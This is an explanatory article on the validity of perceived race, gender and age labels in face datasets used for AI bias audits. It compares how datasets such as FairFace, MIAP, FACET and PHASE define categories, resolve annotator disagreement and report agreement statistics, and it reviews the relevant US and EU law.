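# Validity of Perceived Race, Gender and Age Labels in Datasets for Auditing AI Bias

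## What is a perceived demographic label, and why do bias audits rely on it?

A bias audit tests whether an AI system treats some groups of people worse than others. The auditor runs the system on many cases, sorts the cases by group and compares an outcome such as the error rate or the approval rate. The difference in that outcome between two groups is the disparity. Sorting the cases requires knowing each person's group, but often nobody has asked the people themselves. Instead, an observer looks at a face, reads a name or listens to a voice and chooses a race, gender or age bracket, which is called a perceived label.

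The best-known audit of face analysis, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), worked this way. It tested three commercial services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classified photographs of faces as "male" or "female". The test images were official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Three annotators, including Buolamwini and Gebru, labelled each portrait as female or male based on the person's name, title and appearance. A dermatologist made the final decision on skin type, using the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru then calculated each service's error rate for each group.

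| Service | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The audit was influential. IBM no longer makes face analysis software and Microsoft decided to retire gender classification from faces, according to *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, a retrospective by the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded.

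Every group's error rate depends on the labels. The gender label affects it in two ways, because it determines which group a portrait is counted in and whether the service's answer is scored as correct. If annotators labelled a man as a woman, a service that correctly returned "male" would be marked wrong, and the error would count toward the women's rate. This risk was small in this audit. The set held about 270 darker-skinned women, so Microsoft's 20.8% error rate amounts to some 56 portraits, and a handful of labelling mistakes would change the rate by a point or two, too little to account for it. Members of parliament are also easy to label because their names and titles support the impression from the photograph, whereas annotators labelling pictures of strangers don't have that information.

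### Four answers for one person

A hypothetical woman has a Black Brazilian mother and a father whose parents came from Lebanon. When a form asks for her race, she ticks "Black" and "White", and this is her self-reported label. An annotator who has only her photograph and a fixed list of options picks "Latina", which is a perceived label. A classifier returns "Middle Eastern" for the same photograph, and this is an inferred label because a model assigned it. Someone also compares the photograph with a chart of skin tones and records 6 out of 10, which describes a physical trait rather than a demographic group.

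None of the four answers has to be a mistake. Her own answer reflects her family, her sense of herself and the options on the form. The annotator's answer is evidence of how strangers see her, or at least strangers with that annotator's background. The classifier's answer is usually based indirectly on human perception, because such models must first learn from data that people have annotated, as Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*.

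Labels can also be inferred from information other than faces. One common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, estimates a person's race from their surname and where they live, using census figures for both. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, call such guesses "imputation" only when an analyst uses them to describe a population or an institution in the aggregate, and never to decide anything about an individual.

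Auditors are drawn to physical traits because these seem to avoid the difficulty of defining race. Buolamwini and Gebru recorded skin type instead of race for two reasons. People who identify as Black in the United States have skin of many hues, so a dataset with plenty of Black faces might still contain few dark ones. Racial categories also change over time and differ between countries, which matters for a dataset drawn from six parliaments. But labelling skin type from a photograph still requires judgement. They merged the six Fitzpatrick types into "lighter" and "darker" partly to reduce the effect of labels that were off by one type, since they had neither a spectrophotometer nor the questionnaire that normally goes with the scale. Schumann and colleagues go further and class skin tone as a subjective attribute, in contrast to gender identity and age.

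The same distinction applies to gender and age. The Chicago woman's gender identity is hers to state, while an annotator can judge only how she presents herself. Her age, unlike her gender identity, is a matter of record. If the annotator puts her in the bracket "30 to 39", the label is wrong as a statement of her age, although it may accurately record how old she looks. Whether an auditor needs her actual age or her apparent age depends on what the audit is for.

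### Why nobody asked

Auditors often can't ask the people in an image dataset to report their own race, gender or age. MegaFace, a large face recognition dataset, contains a million images selected by running a face detector on photographs from the sharing site Flickr. The people in them never reported their demographics, and tracing them now would be a research project in itself. With image generators, the people pictured do not exist. An auditor who asks a model for a hundred pictures of doctors and wants to know how many show women can therefore use only perceived or inferred labels.

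Researchers can recruit volunteers and ask them for their demographic details. Casual Conversations, a video dataset, includes participants' self-reported gender and age, but annotators labeled their skin tone. Schumann and colleagues observe that such datasets are expensive and tend to be very clean, unlike the badly lit, half-turned faces that a deployed system encounters. An auditor who insists on self-reports may therefore test the system on unusually easy material. The captions that already accompany many images are a cheaper source, but a caption that mentions "a woman on a bicycle" is also a perceived label, and it was not written with audits in mind.

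Companies could ask their users for demographic data, but their staff often lack it too. Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) interviewed 38 practitioners for *What We Can’t Measure, We Can’t Understand* and found that they often could not get the data they felt they needed to detect bias. Some users do not want to tell a large institution their race or sexual orientation. Dong and Wang add that a voluntary question introduces selection bias, since the people who answer may differ from those who decline.

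Surveys are the main exception, and researchers use them heavily. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, reviewed more than 500 articles on fairness and found that the most popular dataset, Adult, appeared in 118 of them. It consists of answers to the US Current Population Survey of March 1994. However, a demographic column in a dataset does not guarantee that its labels are reliable. Many experiments have used German Credit, the third most popular dataset with 35 articles, to test for sex discrimination, although its documentation shows that nobody can reliably recover the applicants' sex from it.

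Privacy law can also make existing labels harder to check. The Algorithmic Justice League no longer distributes the parliamentary portraits from *Gender Shades* because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) now protects many of them. It has released the services' original outputs instead. Other researchers can use these to recheck the arithmetic, but they can't get the photographs from the League to check the labels themselves.

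### What the law allows

In the United States, the legal obstacle to collecting demographic data is clearest in consumer credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act outlaws discrimination by lenders, and the regulation that implements it limits what they can ask applicants. According to the FDIC's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, a chapter of guidance for bank examiners, a creditor "shall not inquire" about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex unless an exception applies. When the Federal Reserve Board revised the regulation in 2003, it kept this ban for non-mortgage credit but added an exception for self-tests, in which a lender checks its own conduct. For certain loans secured on a dwelling, however, mortgage disclosure law generally requires lenders to collect race, ethnicity and sex, according to commentary from the CFPB, the federal agency for consumer finance.

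Mortgage auditors can therefore use recorded demographics, while car loan auditors usually have to estimate them. According to Dong and Wang, the agency itself relied on imputed race when it looked for racial disparities in car lending in 2013. It had to infer race from surnames and addresses because of a ban meant to prevent discrimination.

France restricts racial data much more broadly. Under its policy of race-blindness, the state does not collect racial statistics or define racial categories, and Dong and Wang note that many other European countries have similar policies. Researchers in France have instead used the country where a person's parents were born. People can report this accurately, but it misses anyone whose family has been in France for several generations.

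Article 5(1)(g) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use biometric data, such as facial images, to sort individuals by race, political opinion, religion, sexual orientation and a few other characteristics, but not gender or age. The article exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) explain that developers may need such labels to make sure their data represent all groups equally. A developer may therefore run a race classifier on a lawfully acquired set of photographs to check which groups are missing, but a shop may not run the same classifier on customers as they walk in. The Commission also considers sorting by skin colour to be outside the ban. Human annotators are not covered either, since the article applies only to AI systems. Photographs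 scraped from the web may not count as lawfully acquired, so the exemption might not cover them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the relation between this ban and the GDPR still needs clarifying.

The second provision concerns what the GDPR calls special categories of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin but not gender or age. Article 10(5) of the Act originally let providers of high-risk systems, such as systems that screen job applicants, use these data in exceptional cases to find and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a, which extends the permission to organisations that deploy high-risk systems and to the providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July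 2026. They added new bans to Article 5 but did not change its ban on biometric categorisation.

Under *Article 4a* of the EU AI Act, an organisation may use special-category data to detect and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must secure and pseudonymise the data, limit their re-use, control who sees them, keep them from other parties, delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, and record its reasons for using them. A company could ask its users for their race and audit its own product with the answers, but the article does not appear to let it pass those answers to an independent auditor. Guessing users' race may not avoid these conditions, because the European Data Protection Board considers that an inference about a sensitive characteristic may itself count as special-category data, as the Future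 of Privacy Forum points out.

### Consistent labels and correct labels

Annotators will continue to supply many of the labels, so auditors need ways to judge them. Two properties, reliability and construct validity, are easy to confuse. Reliability is how consistently the same item gets the same label when it is labelled again, either by a second annotator or by the same one a week later. Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the concept it is claimed to capture, and so supports the claims people base on it.

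Whether a measurement is valid depends on what it is used for. A bathroom scale that always reads 5 kg too high will show 75 kg every time a 70 kg man steps on it. Its readings are perfectly reliable, but they are wrong as a measure of his weight. He can still use them to find out whether he has lost weight since last month, because the same error is in both readings and cancels out.

Ten annotators who share one idea of what a Latino face looks like can agree on every photograph and still disagree with many of the people photographed. Their labels would be a poor measure of identity but might be a good measure of how strangers classify faces. Dong and Wang distinguish validity from legitimacy, which concerns whether a guess about someone's gender deserves any authority over that person's own account. They hold that a guess can lack legitimacy and still help to measure discrimination against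 women.

Reliability is the easier property to check, because it needs only a second opinion. The obvious statistic is the share of items on which two annotators agree, but that share flatters them whenever one group dominates the dataset. Two people who label nearly everyone White will agree most of the time without looking at the pictures. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

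It equals 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Suppose two annotators sort 100 faces into White and not White. Each calls 90 of them White, and they agree on 86. Those totals permit only one arrangement:

| | Second annotator: White | Second annotator: not White |
|---|---|---|
| **First annotator: White** | 83 | 7 |
| **First annotator: not White** | 7 | 3 |

If the two annotators had labelled at random while keeping their totals of 90 White and 10 not White, both would have chosen White with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both would have chosen not White with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.04 / 0.18, or about 0.22. The bottom row of the table shows that the second annotator agreed on three of the ten faces that the first called not White. If an auditor compared error rates for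 the two groups, the White group would be fairly stable, but membership of the comparison group would depend largely on which annotator labelled the faces.

Kappa depends on the mix of faces as well as on the annotators' skill. If each annotator had called 50 of the 100 faces White and they had again agreed on 86, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.72. Equally careful annotators may therefore produce a low kappa on a mostly White dataset and a high one on a balanced dataset. Readers can tell whether this has happened only if the publisher also gives the number of faces in each group.

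## How do annotators assign race, gender and age to people in images?

Annotators label each photograph by choosing from a list of options. The people who design the labeling process write that list, pick the photographs and decide how much of each one to show. A rule then combines several annotators' answers into one label or discards the photograph. The same face may get a different label under a different list or rule, even if the annotators see the same thing in it.

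Four datasets show how widely the designs vary. The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark is the set of official portraits used in *Gender Shades*. For *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) collected 108,501 faces, mostly from Flickr, and tried to balance them across seven racial groups. *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (Schumann, Ricco and colleagues, 2021) describes MIAP (More Inclusive Annotations for People), Google's relabelling of 100,000 pictures from Open Images, a large collection of Flickr photographs. *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) is a Meta test set of about 32,000 images of 50,000 people, each fitting at least one of 52 occupations or pastimes, such as nurse or guitarist.

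| | Pilot Parliaments | FairFace | MIAP | FACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gender options** | female, male | female, male | predominantly feminine, predominantly masculine, unknown | more stereotypically female attributes, more stereotypically male attributes, outside the gender binary, cannot be determined |
| **Age options** | none | nine bands, from 0–2 to 70+ | young, middle, older, unknown | under 25, 25–65, over 65, cannot be determined |
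| **Race or skin** | six skin types | seven races | none | ten skin tones |
| **Annotators per person** | three, plus a dermatologist for skin type | three, or six after a three-way split | not stated | one, but three for skin tone |
| **Rule for disputes** | dermatologist decides skin type; none stated for gender | second round of votes, then discard | not stated | none for gender and age; all skin tone votes published |

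### Where the categories come from

Kärkkäinen and Joo started from the US Census Bureau's categories, which they list as White, Black, Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander, Native American and Latino. They adapted this list to what they thought annotators could see. They acknowledged that Latino is often treated as an ethnicity, but kept it as a race that annotators could judge "from the facial appearance". They separated Middle Eastern, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian faces because these "look clearly distinct", and dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders after finding very few examples. The final list has no "mixed" or "other" category, so a photo of a Native American woman could stay in the dataset only under another group's label.

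The finer categories are useful because, if a dataset files Middle Eastern faces under White, auditors can't use it to find out whether a system fails on them. But the claim that the groups look clearly distinct is doubtful. When Kärkkäinen and Joo tried their own classifier on pictures from other sources, it matched the annotators' label for 93% of White faces and only 25% of Latino ones. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, found evidence that racial categories encode stereotypes and exclude ethnic groups that do not conform to them. Gustafson and colleagues cite that work among their reasons for leaving race out of FACET. They add that race is not visually salient and that people find it distressing when others misclassify them. Without race labels, auditors can't use FACET to test whether a system works worse for Latinos.

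Buolamwini and Gebru labelled the portraits in the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark "female" or "male" because the three services they were testing returned those labels, although they called this view of gender reductionist. None of the companies documented whether its service was meant to detect gender identity or biological sex. The benchmark's labels have a clearer meaning because they record whether annotators perceived each person as a woman or a man.

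In MIAP, Schumann and colleagues replaced those two words with "predominantly feminine" and "predominantly masculine" to acknowledge that gender presentation is complex. They offered no "non-binary" option because nobody can see another person's gender identity in a photograph. FACET did include an option for people whose attributes fall outside the gender binary, but annotators chose it for only 95 of 49,551 people. Gustafson and colleagues required at least 50 examples from both groups to compare a classifier's performance within an occupation or pastime, and 95 people could meet that threshold in one category at most. An auditor who wants to compare them with other groups has to pool the categories.

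Age bands are numeric, but dataset designers still choose where to put the borders. FairFace uses 0–2, 3–9, 10–19 and then ten-year bands up to 70 and over. FACET has borders at 25 and 65, which its designers took from a United Nations classification after merging two adult groups. FairFace's 20–29 band straddles FACET's border at 25, so researchers cannot convert one dataset's labels into the other's. Researchers also merge FairFace's bands for their own studies. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025), an audit of models that process both images and text, counts everyone from 50 upwards as "old". *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) puts people from 40 to 59 in one band and starts the next at 60. Results for "older people" can therefore describe a group that starts at 50 in one study and at 60 in another.

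### Which people reach the annotators

In the original Open Images, a classifier helped select the pictures. It proposed labels for each image, such as "person", "woman" or "suit", and annotators confirmed or rejected them. Other annotators then drew boxes around whatever matched the most specific confirmed labels. For one picture of a woman among men in suits, the classifier had proposed "person" and "woman" but not "man", so the annotators drew a box around the woman and none around the men.

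For MIAP, annotators instead drew a box around every person before judging gender and age. They added missing boxes to 30,474 of the 100,000 images. Images with missing boxes were more strongly associated with people labelled "predominantly feminine" than with people labelled "predominantly masculine". Schumann and colleagues suggest that the word "girl" may be part of the reason, because English speakers use it for women of any age, while "boy" usually means a child. If the classifier proposed "girl" and the annotators rejected it for a grown woman, nothing prompted them to try "woman" instead.

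In FairFace, perceived labels affected which faces were sampled. Kärkkäinen and Joo had 7,125 random faces labelled and used the results to estimate the racial composition of each country's pictures. They then drew more pictures from some countries than others, and stopped sampling the United States and Europe once they had enough White faces. A Black woman photographed in Lyon was therefore less likely to enter the dataset than one photographed in Lagos. As a result, White faces probably come disproportionately from richer countries, and a gap in error rates between White and Black faces may partly reflect differences in cameras, lighting or clothing.

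FACET's designers started with about six million captioned images and searched the captions for words related to the 52 occupations and pastimes. Annotators then rejected roughly 80% of the candidates. They excluded every image with more than five matching people, so FACET is a poor test of how systems handle crowds.

Labels also depend on how much of the picture annotators see and what they know about the person, so the label "female" rests on quite different cues from one dataset to the next. For FairFace, Kärkkäinen and Joo used a detector to locate faces and set a minimum size of 50 by 50 pixels. The dataset's online repository offers one version with a narrow margin around each face and another with a much wider one, but the 2019 paper does not state which version the annotators saw. If they saw the wider one, a headscarf or a shop sign in Arabic may have decided a vote, and a researcher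 who downloads the narrow version might not see it. MIAP's annotators judged whole figures and could assign a gender presentation even when the face was hidden. The parliamentary annotators knew each person's name and title.

### What the annotators are told

The MIAP guidelines are unusually explicit about stereotypes. They state that "no single aspect of a person's appearance" defines gender expression, so someone wearing jewellery, for example, may still present as predominantly masculine. The example pictures included women with short hair. The guidelines instructed annotators to consider the person's whole appearance and to choose "unknown" if the image contained too little information.

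The guidelines required annotators who hesitated between two age groups to choose the older one. This makes borderline labels more consistent, but it also shifts them all toward the older group. Annotators label people "young" only if they clearly look young, and "middle" if they might be either. Schumann and colleagues give no ages in years for these groups, so the boundary depends on what each annotator thinks of as young.

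Annotators chose "unknown" for the gender presentation of 40% of the 454,331 people in MIAP, and for the age of 40%. In FACET, they could not determine gender presentation for 11% of people or age group for 21%. Much of the difference is probably because MIAP includes every distant figure in the background. Before publishing MIAP, Google also set gender presentation to "unknown" for everyone labelled "young", as a precaution against misuse, so auditors can use the dataset to compare adults by gender presentation but can't compare girls with boys.

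Kärkkäinen and Joo recruited FairFace's annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They do not report the question they asked annotators or mention an option to decline to answer. If there was no such option, a worker who could not tell whether a blurred toddler was a boy or a girl had to guess, and the guess counted as much as a confident answer.

Gustafson and colleagues asked FACET's annotators to label the "apparent attributes" of one person at a time and to mark whatever they could not determine. They gave annotators example pictures for every option, and those for each hair colour or occupation included at least one person who looked more stereotypically male and one who looked more stereotypically female. Sony AI's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* describes a similar practice, with examples that cover different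 skin tones and perceived genders.

FACET also trained its annotators and selected those who labelled people much as its researchers did, which complicates its claim to diversity. Meta recruited annotators in the United States, Colombia, Egypt, Kenya, the Philippines and Taiwan, and an appendix also lists Spain. Before working on the dataset, they had to label practice images that the researchers had already labelled, and only those whose answers matched closely enough passed. Pass rates differed considerably between regions. Gustafson and colleagues intended the test to screen out careless or biased annotators, and it probably did, but it would also screen out a careful annotator in Cairo whose idea of a feminine appearance differed from that of the team at Meta.

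### Turning votes into a label

Taking the majority of several votes protects well against slips, but it helps much less when a face is ambiguous. If 95% of viewers would call a face male and three of them vote independently, the majority will be "male" 99% of the time. If only 60% would call it male, the majority will be "male" 65% of the time, hardly better than a single vote. When both faces are labeled "male" and the dataset publishes only the majority label, an auditor can't tell from the labels which face was ambiguous.

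For FairFace, Kärkkäinen and Joo accepted any label that at least two of three workers chose. If all three disagreed, they sent the image to three new workers and discarded it if those workers also disagreed. Three votes on two gender options always produce a majority, so this rule could catch disagreements about race and age but not about gender. Because the rule discarded whole images, a face could apparently be dropped over its age even if every worker agreed on its race. Kärkkäinen and Joo do not report how many images they lost this way.

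The dataset's curators considered the surviving labels still noisy, so they trained a model on them, ran it over the same images and rechecked the faces where its predictions differed from the workers' labels. According to Fabris and colleagues, the curators did this rechecking by hand, so the research team, not the crowd, made the final decision on the most contested faces. The check is useful for finding isolated mistakes, because a model that has learned the general pattern will predict a different label. It is much less useful for finding mistakes that the workers shared. If most of them labelled Algerian faces Latino, the model would learn to do the same, and the curators would have no reason to recheck those faces.

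Other datasets require more agreement. *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues, 2020) describes PubFig, a set of celebrity photographs whose creators kept a label only if all three workers gave it. Under that rule, a face that 95% of viewers call male keeps a gender label 86% of the time, while a face that 60% call male keeps one only 28% of the time. The remaining labels are more reliable, but they belong mostly to people who look typical of their group. An audit using such data would therefore provide little evidence about how a system treats people who look less typical.

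The public records used for MORPH, a dataset of photographs, listed 33 people as one race in some pictures and another race in others. The MORPH team settled some of these cases by using the race listed for at least half of a person's pictures, and others by looking at the pictures until the team broadly agreed. Where race was hard to guess, as with some people of mixed race, they changed the label to "Other".

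In FACET, only one annotator judged each person's gender and age, so the designers relied on training annotators rather than on a vote. For skin tone, they collected three judgements per person, asked each annotator to choose at least two neighbouring tones, and published how often each tone was chosen. An auditor can therefore see disagreement about a person's skin tone, but not about their gender or age.

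A single annotator is sometimes enough to check whether a dataset is balanced. Before building their own benchmark, Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether two existing face datasets, IJB-A and Adience, contained enough darker-skinned people. One of them labelled the skin type of every person in both, except for 90 people in Adience whose pictures were too unclear. By those labels, 80% of the people in IJB-A and 86% in Adience had lighter skin. A second annotator would surely have put some people in the other group, but hardly enough to make either dataset balanced.

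### How little most datasets document

Scheuerman and colleagues collected 277 research papers on face analysis from 2014 to 2019 and examined the documentation of 92 image datasets mentioned in them. Of these, 33 gave a gender label for every image, and 15 of the 33 also gave a race label, a term that the survey used broadly enough to include skin colour. The documentation was sparse:

| | Race labels | Gender labels |
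|---|---|---|
| Datasets with a label for every image | 15 | 33 |
| Describe how annotators worked | 6 | 4 |
| Also give a source for the categories | 3 | 2 |

Only the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark and IBM's Diversity in Faces gave a source for their gender categories. Scheuerman and colleagues counted any explanation of the process, however brief. Dataset creators explained gender less often than race, perhaps because they assumed that anyone can tell a man from a woman.

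Some of the undocumented categories are hard to interpret. The Radboud Faces Database divides people into "Caucasian" and "Moroccan". PubFig has labels for "male" and "attractive woman", but none for women in general. An auditor who used "attractive woman" to mean "female" would leave out every woman the workers did not find attractive.

Without documentation, nobody can repeat the annotation procedure to check whether the labels are accurate, and the survey did not test this. Missing documentation does not prove that the annotators were careless. MIAP and FACET appeared after the survey and have far more documentation. FACET's appendix includes answers to a standard questionnaire about annotation work, covering how its designers selected and paid the annotators. Schumann and colleagues describe MIAP's instructions in detail but still do not say how many annotators judged each person. Kärkkäinen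 and Joo likewise give FairFace's voting rule but not the question that annotators answered.

### One photograph in two datasets

FairFace and MIAP both draw on Flickr, so the same photograph could end up in either. Suppose a 24-year-old woman from Marseille with Algerian parents posts a picture of herself at an open-air concert. She has short dark hair and wears a loose jacket.

If FairFace's creators reach the picture after they have stopped sampling Europe, it never enters the dataset. Suppose they reach it earlier. Of the workers who might see her face, 40% would choose Latino, 35% Middle Eastern and 25% White. The chance that three independent workers give three different answers is 6 × 0.40 × 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.21, so there is about a one in five chance that the picture goes to a second round. If two matching votes are enough in that round too, the possible outcomes are:

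| Result of the voting | Probability |
|---|---|
| Latino | 43% |
| Middle Eastern | 34% |
| White | 19% |
| Discarded | 4% |

The paper is unclear on whether two matching votes were enough in the second round. If all three new workers had to agree, the chance of discarding the picture would rise from 4% to 18%. In this case, two of the first three workers label the woman Latino, two take her for a man, and all three put her in the 20–29 age band. The model then predicts the same labels, so no curator looks at the picture again.

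For MIAP, an annotator sees her whole figure and is not asked about race. The guidelines warn against relying on details like her short hair and jacket, which suggest a man, so the annotator selects "unknown" for gender presentation. She could pass for either "young" or "middle", so the annotator follows the tie-breaking rule and selects "middle" for age. If the annotator had selected "young", Google would have published her gender presentation as "unknown" regardless of the annotator's answer for gender.

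If a system failed on this photograph, an audit with FairFace would count the failure as an error on Latino men in their twenties. An audit with MIAP would count it as an error on the middle age group and exclude it from any comparison between women and men.

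## How far do annotators and datasets agree on the labels?

When annotators judge ordinary pictures from the web, they agree closely on gender and much less on age or race. The most complete figures come from PHASE, a set of labels that Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023) describe in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*. The researchers took pictures from Google Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3.3 million captioned images often used to train models on images and text together. They ran an object detector to find people and discarded crops that were very small, showed several people or did not come from a photograph, which left 35,347 people in 18,889 images.

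Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged each person. For gender, age, race and skin tone they saw only the cut-out, so the rest of the picture could not sway them. The list of races was FairFace's seven plus "other", and every question had an "unsure" option. Garcia and colleagues measured agreement on the 26,514 people from the collection's training images:

| | Options besides "unsure" | All three workers agree | At least two agree | Fleiss' kappa |
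|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gender** | 2 | 92.5% | 99.6% | 0.89 |
| **Age** | 5 | 48.8% | 97.2% | 0.44 |
| **Race** | 8 | 50.9% | 90.1% | 0.41 |
| **Skin tone, six types** | 6 | 27.1% | 86.3% | 0.24 |
| **Skin tone, lighter or darker** | 2 | 80.0% | 99.4% | 0.59 |

These figures imply that any two workers agreed on gender for about 95% of people, but on age for 65% and on race for 64%. For 39% of people, the published race label reflects only a two-to-one majority. Another 10% got no majority, and the dataset marks them as "disagreement".

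Agreement on race must also differ between groups, although Garcia and colleagues do not break it down. White was the majority label for 62.5% of people. If votes follow the same split, 100 pairs of votes would contain 125 votes for White and 75 for other labels. The two votes differ in 36 of the pairs, and each of those pairs contains at least one vote for another label and at most one for White. So at most 39 of the 75 votes for other labels (52%) can have a matching partner, compared with at least 89 of the 125 votes for White (71%). If an auditor compared White people with everyone else in PHASE, the labels for everyone else would be much less reliable.

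The age labels are probably more reliable than their kappa suggests. The bands were 0–2, 3–14, 15–29, 30–64 and 65 and over, and kappa treats a disagreement between 15–29 and 30–64 as being as serious as one between 0–2 and 65 and over. At least two workers agreed on nearly everyone, so most disagreements were probably between neighbouring bands. The labels may be good enough for comparing children with pensioners, but poor for comparing people in their twenties with people in their thirties.

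### Why gender scores so high

Both rows for skin tone come from the same answers. After the workers had finished, Garcia and colleagues merged the three lighter types into one group and the three darker types into another, which raised kappa from 0.24 to 0.59. Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for how broad the categories are. Two broad options leave few ways to disagree, and most people's faces, hair and clothes lead nearly all viewers to choose the same one.

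An auditor can't use this agreement to judge the labels given to people who are neither men nor women. If 1% of the people in the training images, or 265, were non-binary, and all three workers agreed on "man" or "woman" for each of them, every one of those labels would misstate the person's gender without lowering kappa. Workers could choose "unsure", but at most 1.3% of people ended up with a label other than "man" or "woman", compared with the 40% labelled "unknown" in MIAP.

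The workers did not all agree on the gender of roughly 2,000 people in the training images. Some of those images may be dark or blurred. Others probably show women and men whose appearance does not fit gender conventions, and a gender classifier may well misclassify them. An auditor who drops these people to get cleaner labels could report an error rate that is too low.

### Easier faces, higher agreement

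Some projects report far better agreement than PHASE, largely because their faces are easier to label. *SynPain* (Taati, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025) describes SynPAIN, a dataset of generated faces for testing software that detects pain. It has one neutral and one expressive picture of each of 5,355 invented people. Two annotators labelled them with a kappa of 1.00 for both gender and age, and 0.92 for race.

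The perfect score for age in SynPAIN was achieved on an easy task. Everyone in the dataset is meant to be either 20 to 35 or 75 to 93 years old, so the annotators only had to tell young adults from people 75 or older. PHASE's workers had a harder task because they had to distinguish people as close in age as 29 and 30.

The prompts also made race easier to label. They mostly named nationalities, such as Spanish or Dutch for White and Nigerian or Gabonese for Black, and they excluded hats, glasses, scarves and turbans. Taati and colleagues then removed pictures that did not follow the prompt or looked unrealistic. The faces in some groups were rather alike. Using face recognition software, the team found that 5.7% of pairs of East Asian women were very similar, compared with 0.3% of pairs of White men. They had used only nine nationalities to generate East Asian faces, but 43 to generate White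 ones.

Even with such material, one annotator's race labels differed from the prompts for 7% of faces and the other's for 9.5%. Their kappa of 0.92 means that they agreed with each other on almost 94% of faces, since chance agreement is one in five for five groups of about equal size. Together, these figures imply that on roughly 3–5% of faces, both annotators chose the same race but the prompt had specified a different one. An auditor who looked only at kappa would count those faces as successes.

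Pinhanez, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Creating an African American-Sounding TTS*, deliberately selected faces that nearly everyone would label the same way, because they wanted to test whether people would match a synthetic voice to a Black woman's face. They started with about 200 generated faces for each of three races (Black, White and Asian), picked 25 of each that looked unambiguous to them, and showed these 75 faces to 130 people recruited online. They kept a face if at least 90% of its viewers gave it the intended race and no other, or more than 85% if over 15 people had judged it. Average agreement on the 30 faces they kept was 95%.

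Viewers disagreed sharply about some of the other faces, although the team had already screened them for ambiguity. For one face intended as Black, ten people chose Black, ten chose Latino and six chose something else. For one intended as White, 16 chose Latino and 12 chose White.

The rule also lets in some faces by chance. If 80% of all viewers would call a face Black, it has a 38% chance of getting at least nine "Black" votes from the first ten. New viewers would therefore probably agree on the chosen faces somewhat less than 95% of the time. Pinhanez and colleagues call the sets stereotypical and do not allow other uses of them.

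Observers' answers can also determine which people an agreement figure covers. In *Inter-Observer Agreement on Subjects' Race and Race-Informative Characteristics* (Edgar, Daneshvari and colleagues, 2011), at least two observers judged the race of each of 1,919 orthodontic patients from Albuquerque, New Mexico. The observers saw photographs, names and addresses, and could tick more than one race. Among the 1,521 patients for whom both observers ticked exactly one race, kappa was 0.98 for African Americans, 0.92 for European Americans, 0.89 for Asian Americans, 0.87 for Hispanic Americans and 0.85 for Native Americans. Where at least one observer ticked several races, overall agreement was 66%.

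The Albuquerque observers relied heavily on names, especially for Asian and Hispanic patients, while PHASE's workers had no names to use. The observers also came from a single university department and knew the local population. The gap between 0.41 in PHASE and 0.85 or more in Albuquerque therefore reflects differences in the information available, the patients and the exclusions at least as much as the observers' skill.

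### Who is looking

PHASE's workers had fairly similar backgrounds. Each had to fill in a survey, and of the 84 who did, 73.8% were from the United States and 20.2% from India. Only 14.3% placed their own skin among the three darker types, and nobody reported a gender other than man or woman. Garcia and colleagues suspect that this similarity raised agreement on race. They released the anonymised survey responses with the individual votes, so other researchers can check whether, for example, American and Indian workers label the same faces differently.

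FACET cannot be used to measure how far annotators agree on gender or age, because Gustafson and colleagues collected only one judgement per person. Schumann and colleagues tested the effect of annotators' region, but for skin tone. The best evidence on race comes from psychology and sociology, mostly in the United States.

Albuja, Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *Hypodescent or ingroup overexclusion*, compared two explanations of how people label ambiguous faces of mixed Black and White ancestry. In hypodescent, the habit behind the American "one-drop rule", viewers assign such a face to the socially subordinate group, so everyone would label it Black. In ingroup overexclusion, viewers place an ambiguous face outside their own group, whatever that group's status. They asked 215 children from the Chicago area, and their parents, whether a multiracial face looked more like a White face or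 a Black one.

*How People Perceive Multiracial Faces Isn't Always So Black and White* (Duke Today, 2023) reports that White children categorized multiracial faces as Black more often than White, while Black children did the opposite. Biracial children also leaned towards White, but less strongly, and parents showed the same pattern as their children. A majority vote on the label for these faces would therefore depend on the racial makeup of the annotators.

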